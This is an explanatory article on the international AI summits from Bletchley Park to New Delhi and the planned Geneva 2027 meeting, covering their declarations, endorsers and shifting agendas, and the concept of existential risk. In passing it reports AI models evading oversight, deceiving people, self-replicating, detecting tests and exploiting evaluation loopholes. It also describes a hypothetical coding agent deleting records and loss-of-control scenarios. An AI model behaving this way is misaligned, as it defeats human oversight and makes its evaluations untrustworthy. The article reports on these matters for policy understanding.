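# Existential risk, inequality, data scarcity and environmental cost on the agenda of international AI summits

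## What the international AI summits are and which harms they discuss

The international AI summits are meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) with each other, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted later ones. At each summit, governments endorse a declaration, which is a short, legally non-binding statement of shared aims.

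The British organisers focused on the danger from the most capable AI models. Later hosts kept that subject on the agenda to varying degrees and added unequal access to AI, data supply and energy use.

### Who convenes, who attends, who signs

The host government convenes the summit and chooses its title and themes. Britain called the first meeting to work out next steps for the safe development of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Swiss Federal Council has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for 2027 and expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs, according to its announcement, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Hosts often share the chair with another country. Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting, India co-chaired the Paris summit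 a year before hosting its own, and the United Arab Emirates will co-chair Geneva before hosting in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

The participants have varied from summit to summit. At Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from ten companies and laboratories, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not to this one, and did the same for Seoul, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Seoul Summit*. In Seoul the leaders met by video link and only the ministers came in person. New Delhi was far bigger, a five-day event with heads of state and company chiefs and the first of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s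 AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Geneva will be more modest, and Switzerland is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

| Date | Host | Official title | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
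| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France with India (Paris) | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |
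| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland with the United Arab Emirates (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | – |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The figures for the first two summits come from the official texts, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sources differ on the other two. The French presidency gave a figure of 61 countries for Paris, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), while the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries and two organisations, 60 in total. The New Delhi total rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS'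 *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now publishes has 92 names.

### How a declaration comes about, and why it binds nobody

Officials settle the wording before a summit, so leaders can add names after it. *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, describes this process for the Paris summit. On 2 December 2024, the member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate. They discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and had the final version on 4 February. Two days later, before the summit opened, every delegation voted to endorse it, as the Council announced in *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy attached a note that it would decide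 later whether to join one of the initiatives in the text, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details about the platform.

The wording of a summit declaration can still change slightly between the circulated draft and the published text. In the version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, the signatories declared that they had worked towards a mapping of existing AI governance. In the published statement, they only take note of discussions in other forums. The New Delhi declaration changed less. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of 10 February, has the full text, with a blank for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers. The body of the final declaration differs from it only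 in corrections of spelling and grammar.

Unlike a state that ratifies a treaty, a government that endorses a summit declaration takes on no duties that other states can hold it to, and no court or inspector follows up. The European Commission told member states in advance that the Paris statement would be a "non-binding instrument". The drafters in New Delhi went further and called nearly every initiative in their declaration "voluntary". The declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah reported in *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

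Because countries give up so little by signing, refusing probably sends a stronger message than signing does. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration and did not at first explain why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). They faced no legal consequences, and a year later both endorsed the New Delhi text.

The meetings have produced some results. At Bletchley the American and British governments announced public institutes for AI safety, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent for such institutes to cooperate as a network, which CSIS counted as a substantive result. The Bletchley governments also asked for a regular scientific assessment of AI risks, whose second edition is Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But these efforts rest on goodwill,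 and some politicians want more than that. The Swiss minister in charge, Albert Rösti, wants a joint declaration from Geneva that governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Members of all six groups in the lower house of the Swiss parliament have asked for verifiable results instead of non-binding statements of intent, as Swissinfo reported in *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the cabinet now recommends that parliament accept their motion.

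### The technical vocabulary

The AI models discussed at the summits are neural networks, which consist of many layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Developers *train* the network on examples rather than writing rules into it by hand. They run a very large collection of text, images or sound (the *training data*) through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later attempts come out better. As a result, new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and researchers still poorly understand what goes on inside a model, which matters a good deal for the safety debate.

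After training, a model responds to each request by computing a reply from its weights, which is called *inference*. Developers pay for training up front, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users. Harder requests also cost more because developers now let models work through intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps have brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

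Both stages need *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that keep them running. A company must spend hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, data and skilled staff to develop a leading system from scratch.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Governments adopted roughly this definition at Bletchley. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that qualified in 2023 no longer does, even though its capabilities have not changed.

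A developer may keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it may publish them. A model with published weights is called an *open-weight model*, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Researchers and poorer institutions gain a lot from this, but nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

### Four concerns on one agenda

In April 2024, three weeks before the Seoul summit, the news agency Reuters published a preview that appeared in Turkey as Daily Sabah's *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). Its reporters wrote that attention had turned from existential risk to the resources that AI needs, above all data and electricity. They named three "thornier questions" that were unlikely to draw as many famous guests as Bletchley had: the use of copyright material, data scarcity and environmental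 impact. (They also reported that Canada and the Netherlands would stay away. Both governments ended up among the endorsers of the ministers' statement.)

That list doesn't include inequality. The closest the article comes is a remark by Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the policy debate had expanded to include market concentration. The South Korean hosts made "inclusivity" an official theme a few weeks later. If we add inequality and treat copyright as one cause of data scarcity, the summit agenda covers four concerns: existential risk, inequality, data scarcity and environmental cost.

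*Existential risk* is the chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The route researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. Summit texts more often refer to catastrophic harm, which also includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

*Inequality* exists both between and within countries. Some countries have chips, skilled people and a say in the rules, while others have little of these. Within countries, AI may enrich its owners while weakening the position of some workers.

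*Data scarcity* can mean that the world is running short of text and other training material, that a particular language has too little of it, or that plenty exists but its owners restrict its use.

*Environmental cost* covers the electricity, emissions, water, minerals and waste that result from making and running AI hardware and models.

These four sit side by side in speeches, but they are harms of very different shapes.

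| Concern | Who bears it? | When? | Can people undo it? | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Everyone alive, and the generations that would have followed | At an unknown future date, if ever | No, by definition | No; only possible warning signs |
| Inequality | Countries with little access or influence; some groups of workers | Now | Largely, at a price, though an early lead may compound | Yes for access; early signs for jobs |
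| Data scarcity | Developers; speakers of languages with little data | Now for languages; perhaps within years worldwide | Mostly, since people can record, produce or license more | Yes for languages; a worldwide shortage is a forecast |
| Environmental cost | People near data centres and mines; through the climate, everyone | Now, and growing with use | In part; local strain can ease, but emitted carbon dioxide lingers for centuries | Yes in kind; the amounts are harder to establish |

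Policymakers cannot wait for a confirmed case of existential catastrophe before legislating, because by then it would be too late. Bengio and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Their judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, so it does not cover later systems. A sceptic can fairly reply that the absence of any observed case is also what one would expect if the risk were negligible. The absence therefore settles little, and the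 case for or against has to rest on forecasts, experiments and theory.

Facts about inequality are easier to find, and the dispute is over what they mean. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Whether that gap is itself a harm depends on how much people would have benefited from using AI more. The evidence on jobs is thinner. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

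Data centres use electricity and water, and in New Delhi even governments that could agree on little else recognised AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. The open questions are how large the burden is, how fast it is growing and what people get in return. The scientific assessment that grew out of the summits does not answer these questions. Its 2025 edition covered environmental impacts and copyright, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded two of the three questions on the Reuters list.

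Data scarcity differs from the other three topics because, worldwide, it limits developers rather than harming the public. A company that runs out of fresh text finds it harder to improve its next model, and everyone else loses, at most, the improvement. Bengio and colleagues mention data, along with energy, among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Someone who fears loss of control might even welcome the delay. For speakers of a language with little data, however, the shortage is a form of inequality, since models already perform worse in languages that are less common in their training material. The shortage may also protect authors where it results from owners withholding their work from training.

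## How the summit agenda widened between 2023 and 2026

The declaration from the first summit already has a paragraph on inequality. The texts from the second, in Seoul, contain the first passage on AI's energy use and the most specific passages on catastrophic risk in the series. After 2023 governments added subjects, mainly in Seoul and Paris, and stopped writing about catastrophic risk in Paris and New Delhi. The added subjects do not by themselves explain why governments stopped, since in Seoul they added subjects and still wrote about catastrophic risk.

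### Bletchley Park: catastrophic harm and a paragraph on the digital divide

The governments at Bletchley Park warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They thought this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They thought part of the problem was that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their abilities are hard to predict. The word "risk", including plurals and compounds, occurs eighteen times in the declaration the UK government published.

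The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction", though later descriptions of the summit can suggest otherwise. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, describes a rhetoric "focused on existential threats" that marked Bletchley in particular. That may be a fair description of the conversation around the summit. In its summary as chair, the UK government counted loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". But the wording governments endorsed covers any very large-scale harm, including harm from which humanity could recover.

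The 2023 Bletchley Declaration devotes a paragraph to inequality, in which governments noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide" and welcomed policies that help developing countries build AI capacity. The paragraph contains no specific commitments, although Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The declaration mentions the environment only as something AI might help with, listing clean energy, biodiversity and climate among promising uses, and data only as something to protect, alongside privacy. It does not mention copyright or the electricity that AI consumes.

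Participants disagreed more than the declaration suggests. According to the chair's summary, they had "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Some wanted discrimination, false narratives and rising inequality addressed as urgently as frontier models. Others pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some ranked access to data and compute among the most critical conditions for AI safety. Equity was the last item in a list of eight ambitious ideas that participants wanted to revisit at later summits.

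The wider agenda already had advocates in 2023, but the British hosts chose to keep it peripheral. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, gives a reason. The United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and others were already working on the broad social questions and on how to share AI's benefits, and a meeting about extreme risks from advanced models complemented that work.

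### Seoul: three goals side by side

In Seoul the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not rank them. They wanted to bridge AI and digital divides "between and within countries", promote linguistic diversity, and make the technology environmentally sustainable throughout its life cycle.

Their ministers adopted a longer statement the next day, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces beside the leaders' text. It has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Environmental cost appears under innovation, in paragraph 2.4. The ministers encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource consumption, and companies to work on resource-efficient models, low-power AI chips and environmentally friendly data centres. Energy use therefore entered the agenda as an engineering problem,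 without any mention of the people it might harm.

Copyright gets half a sentence in paragraph 2.1, where the ministers recognised that governments should consider legal frameworks for AI, "including personal data, copyright and other intellectual property protections". They did not say whether developers may train models on protected works without permission, which authors and AI companies were disputing. Two paragraphs later, they promised to make AI resources easier to obtain for small firms, universities and individuals "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights", but did not say what to do when the two aims conflict.

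Catastrophic risk stayed on the agenda, and the ministers discussed it in far more detail than the governments at Bletchley had. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by circumventing safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating without human permission. They also planned to identify risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a model would need further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. AI companies made their own safety commitments at the same meeting.

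China attended the Seoul summit but is missing from both lists of endorsers. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) noted that China abstained but that two Chinese firms joined the company commitments.

### Paris: inclusive, sustainable and almost silent on risk

The French hosts named the new subjects in the title of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The governments listed six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good outcomes for workers, sustainability, and international coordination. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority.

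Safety also has its own three-sentence paragraph. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" (false and misleading content). The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. The governments did not mention thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for them by then. *Leaked*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, had pointed out this omission a few days before the summit.

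The signatories wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". The discussion may have been a first, but ministers in Seoul had put the subject in writing nine months earlier. The new elements in Paris were the subject's place among the six priorities and an observatory on AI's energy use. Copyright became less prominent. The signatories mentioned intellectual property once, in a list of topics for "global reflection" that also includes linguistic diversity, gender equality and consumer protection.

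The governments that dropped catastrophic risk were not firm about the harms they chose instead. The main result on energy and jobs was a set of observatories to study them further, as Transformer complained. The most concrete product was a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and France.

Tasioulas and colleagues, however, welcomed the departure from existential threats, even though they considered the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. An assessment on eTrade for all, a site about digital trade and development, praised the summit for bringing "much-needed clarity" to the debate.

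### The quarrel over the Paris statement

The United States and Britain refused to sign, and for very different reasons, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.

The evidence for the American objections comes mainly from press reports that cite unnamed sources and do not quite match. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported during the summit that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio listed the same three objections a few days later without giving a source, and may have relied on the same article. Another Times article, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, lists the disputed words as "inclusive", "sustainable" and "international frameworks". The Financial Times, as summarised by The Wire, cited an official who attributed the refusal to the wording about international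 collaboration. Every version includes some objection to international governance, and most include the environment. Existential risk appears only in the first report and in Torchio's commentary.

If the Americans did make that demand, it probably changed little, because the hosts had already left the subject out. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January, twelve days before the summit ended, that is almost word for word the final text. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said she saw "no evidence" for them. The new American administration had been in office for ten days by 30 January, so it could have influenced the draft, but none of these reporters claimed that it did. The French did not give way on the other two points. The published statement has "sustainable" in its title and refers to the UN General Assembly,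 UNESCO and a planned scientific panel on AI.

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vice-President JD Vance began his speech on the second day by saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies that already dominate the market, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids when AI needed so much of it. He still wanted "international regulatory regimes", but ones that foster AI instead of strangling it.

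Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) reported that minutes before Vance spoke, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for collective efforts to set standards and "address risks". President Emmanuel Macron replied to Vance that global rules were a foundation for AI, alongside innovation. CSIS nevertheless saw much agreement between Macron and Vance, since Macron too had played down rights and risks in favour of opportunity and investment. They disagreed mostly about whether Europe and international bodies should regulate American companies, and about the vocabulary of inclusion and sustainability. Neither asked for catastrophic risk to return to the text.

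People who wanted it back had to meet elsewhere in the city. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes talks in hotels on security threats and a discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room.

Britain, unlike the United States, complained that the declaration said too little. A spokesman said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. The government did not object to sustainability, and it signed separate agreements on that and on cybersecurity at the same summit. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute still found it difficult to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed the American lead.

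Britain's later conduct makes that denial harder to accept. The declaration it signed in New Delhi contains nothing on global governance, and on security it offers little more than a remark that understanding the subject better remains important. By the standard it applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. The simplest explanation for both decisions is that Britain did not want to stand apart from the United States. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that Britain should "strongly consider" declining if the Americans did not sign. But this explanation is inferred from two decisions, and officials may have had reasons they did not give.

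Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. The French presidency's first list of signatories does omit four governments that had endorsed the Bletchley text: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. An omission does not prove a refusal, because a government may not have answered in time.

### New Delhi: seven pillars and no mention of risk

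The Indian hosts arranged their declaration under seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth with social good. The adopted text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The 10 February draft circulated by the Council of the European Union also lacks both words, so nobody removed them at the last minute.

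The paragraph closest to safety is on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Security ordinarily means protection against attackers and misuse. It does not obviously cover a system that escapes human control with no attacker involved, which is the case the ministers in Seoul had described. One could argue that security is just another name for safety, since Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit and the institute still studies dangerous models.

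At Bletchley, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Less than two and a half years later, the text drafted in New Delhi used the word "voluntary" ten times. The drafters applied it to a charter on access to AI resources, to two "commons" (shared collections of tools and of successful uses), and even to a guidance note.

The New Delhi declaration dropped other subjects as well as risk. It does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "governance", "United Nations", "data" or "copyright", so "widening" describes this last step poorly. The agenda had many pillars, but most of them concern the spread of AI to more people and more uses. Energy has its own short section, mainly about making systems efficient.

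| Concern | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Weapons; models that evade oversight; a plan for thresholds | One short paragraph; the only risk named is to information integrity | None; a paragraph on security |
| Inequality | One paragraph on the digital divide | One of three goals | First of six priorities; also jobs and market concentration | Most of the text: access, affordability, skills |
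| Data | Privacy and data protection | Copyright, personal data, linguistic diversity | Intellectual property and linguistic diversity, as topics for reflection | None |
| Environmental cost | None; climate only as a use for AI | Energy and resource use, low-power chips | One of six priorities; an observatory | Energy efficiency as one of seven pillars |

Data scarcity has received the least attention of the three newer concerns. No declaration mentions a worldwide shortage of training data, although Reuters had listed data scarcity among the questions for the Seoul summit.

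The United States endorsed the New Delhi text without softening its position. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the head of the US delegation, repeated the administration's line: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He approved of the summits' move from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". He also attacked "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The American government treats both AI safety and environmental or social concerns as excuses for bureaucratic control, although advocates of these causes often see each other as rivals for attention.

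*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The endorsement is less surprising given the wording, which omits existential risk, the United Nations and the vocabulary of inclusion and sustainability, and includes "respecting national sovereignty". The only remaining reference to the environment is a sentence on AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. Washington could support the main remaining subject, access to AI for poorer countries, for its own reasons. In the same speech, Kratsios warned that developing countries were falling behind and offered them finance and volunteers to help them adopt American technology.

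### How many governments endorsed?

Press reports give several different totals for Paris and for New Delhi, mostly because reporters mixed countries with organisations or counted on different days.

In Paris, the French presidency removed Montenegro and a duplicate entry for Sweden, Free Malaysia Today reported. The list the presidency released on 11 February has 73 lines. They cover 57 states, with Estonia listed twice, and 15 organisations, including UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Tasioulas and colleagues also give the number of states as 57. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states and two organisations, for a total of 60.

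The first figure for New Delhi, 88, consisted of 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The copy of the list from the embassy in Belgrade has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica and Guatemala, which brought the total to the 91 that IANS announced. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries for the same week, which is the 91 without the two organisations. One more country joined later, so the list now has 92 names.

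### Why the agenda widened

The agenda changed with each host, and the hosts' interests may explain why. This explanation fits France well. Macron wanted to present the country as Europe's leader in AI, and announced €109 billion of investment around the summit. Sustainability suited a country with plenty of nuclear electricity, and Macron made the connection openly, contrasting the American president's "drill, baby, drill" with France's "plug, baby, plug". CSIS also thinks that inviting more than a thousand people helped to attract investors. South Korea is a leading maker of chips, and low-power chips appeared in the Seoul text. Nolan reported that many hoped India's summit would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

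This explanation is too easy, because every government has interests in energy, jobs and growth, and one can find a motive for almost any agenda after the fact. It is more convincing where a host departed from what it had agreed to earlier. For example, the thresholds were omitted in Paris even though France had endorsed the plan to develop them.

The agenda may also have widened because more countries took part and poorer ones brought their own priorities, but the order of events suggests that this was not the main cause. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that endorsed the earlier, narrower Bletchley text. The Seoul leaders' declaration, which gave inclusivity the same standing as safety, had only eleven endorsers, the EU and ten rich countries. The number of countries may have affected how specific the texts were, since one that ninety governments can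 accept is likely to be vaguer than one for eleven. CSIS found that the size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder.

The ministers in Seoul wrote about energy and copyright in May 2024, half a year before the American election, so the change of government in Washington cannot explain why new subjects appeared. It might explain the wording in New Delhi. In Paris Modi had asked for global governance and for standards that address risks, but a year later the Indian declaration contained neither "governance" nor "risk". The Indian government may have changed its mind, or it may have worded the declaration to get the American signature. The second explanation fits the pattern of missing words better, but only the negotiators could confirm it.

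Finally, companies had reasons to prefer summits about adoption. CSIS observed that many had kept the safety promises they made in Seoul, but that none of them presented this work on the official stage in Paris, where they showed off new products instead. UKAI, a British trade association, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign and wondered how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity", partly because it did too little to prepare for safety threats. Companies had also taken part in the Bletchley summit, and Vance suspected the dominant ones of wanting regulation because it would strangle their challengers. Industry influence does not explain the shift from safety to investment if it can account equally well for a summit about either.

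On this evidence, the hosts were mostly responsible for the additions, and France for the first omission. An American role is plausible in New Delhi but doubtful before that. Reporters also saw attention outside the summits turning to data and electricity before the Seoul summit met, and any host would have found it hard to keep those subjects off the agenda.

### The United Nations track

While the summits moved from host to host, governments were also building more permanent arrangements for AI at the United Nations. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed that plan. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate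 on the Compact, the panel and other existing efforts.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members had been confirmed by the time of the New Delhi summit, according to Daily Tribune (2026). The panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research for governments. Its members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. They are to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, without prescribing policies. This remit is broader than the current remit of the International AI Safety Report.

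António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the summit in New Delhi that the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". According to Common Dreams, he also warned that AI could deepen inequality and demanded that data centres switch to clean power without passing the costs to vulnerable communities. He did not have to negotiate the wording of his speech with ninety governments.

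The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political counterpart to the panel, is a meeting where governments and other groups discuss the rules for AI. It first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before then, Kratsios had accused it of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The meeting drew more than 1,500 submissions in advance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop the skills and infrastructure for AI. Most other groups put safety first.

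People who submit papers to a UN consultation are unusually interested in the subject, so the result does not measure public opinion. It also concerns priorities, and a government that puts capacity-building first may still care a good deal about safety. Even so, the result makes the New Delhi declaration seem less peculiar to India. Apart from a few intergovernmental bodies, only governments endorse summit texts, and if most governments want capacity above all, a declaration mostly about access is roughly what one should expect. To that extent, the number of participating countries does matter, though more for the later summits than for Seoul.

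Alongside the UN's efforts, China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how China continued to build up the organization around its own AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2026. Over the same months, the American government committed to a voluntary approach centred on security and adoption, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

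### What to expect from Geneva in 2027

The next summit will be held in the city where the Global Dialogue met. Its official theme, innovation and trust, would suit either the Paris statement or the New Delhi declaration, and does not show whether catastrophic risk will return to the agenda. There is pressure for that within Switzerland, where the members of parliament who asked for verifiable results also want the government to put risks at the centre of the summit, Swissinfo reported.

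Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, still favours minimal regulation of AI, according to Blick. A declaration about risk remains possible because such texts are not binding, but his position makes a demanding one less likely. The Swiss also have a diplomatic problem that the British did not have in 2023. The present US government has signed only the New Delhi text, which covers voluntary initiatives and does not contain the word "risk". The United States also signed the Bletchley text, which refers to catastrophic harm, but under a previous government. The Swiss and their Emirati partners have endorsed a text at every summit so far and are free to build on any of them.

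## Existential risk: what it means and how strong the argument is

The governments at Bletchley Park and Seoul wrote about catastrophic harm, and the hosts in Geneva could do so again. Existential risk is a narrower idea that comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for dangers whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortened this to a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord describes three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that the survivors never reverse, and a world permanently locked into a terrible state.

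Both philosophers define an existential catastrophe by whether people could recover from it, and neither sets a number of deaths. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, but Europe recovered within a few centuries, so it was a catastrophe but not an existential one. An ordinary accident, such as a coding agent deleting a company's records, is smaller still. Almost everyone else carries on as before, and the company can restore its backups and change its practices.

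*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme for grading loss of control, with three levels. A deviation is minor and easy to stop. Bounded loss of control does severe harm, but people can end it. Strict loss of control is severe and very hard to end. Only the strict kind could be existential, and even that need not be, since a system could do lasting damage to one country without ruining everyone else's prospects.

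### Three cases

Suppose a small group designs a virus with the help of an AI model and starts a pandemic. This would be catastrophic, but existential only if it killed everyone or left too few survivors to rebuild. The model would have done what its users asked, so this is misuse rather than loss of control, and a more obedient model could make it easier. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) agrees that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but considers it poorly understood how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

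A cyberattack that cut off electricity in several countries for a week would kill people in hospitals and unheated homes. A government might reasonably call that catastrophic, but it would not be existential, because engineers would restore the power and then better protect the grid. Ord would call it at most a risk factor, meaning an event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, for example by provoking a war between nuclear powers.

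The gradual transfer of decisions to AI is harder to classify. Companies, armies and ministries might hand over one decision after another because the systems decide faster and usually better, until people no longer understand enough to take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. It could happen without any deaths, and there may be no specific day on which it occurs. If the transfer is permanent and leaves people with a far worse future than they could have had, it still meets both definitions. If the systems continued to serve people well, the classification would depend on whether self-government is itself part of humanity's potential, which reasonable people disagree about.

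### What the International AI Safety Report found

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member to a panel that advised the writers. The countries include China and India but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

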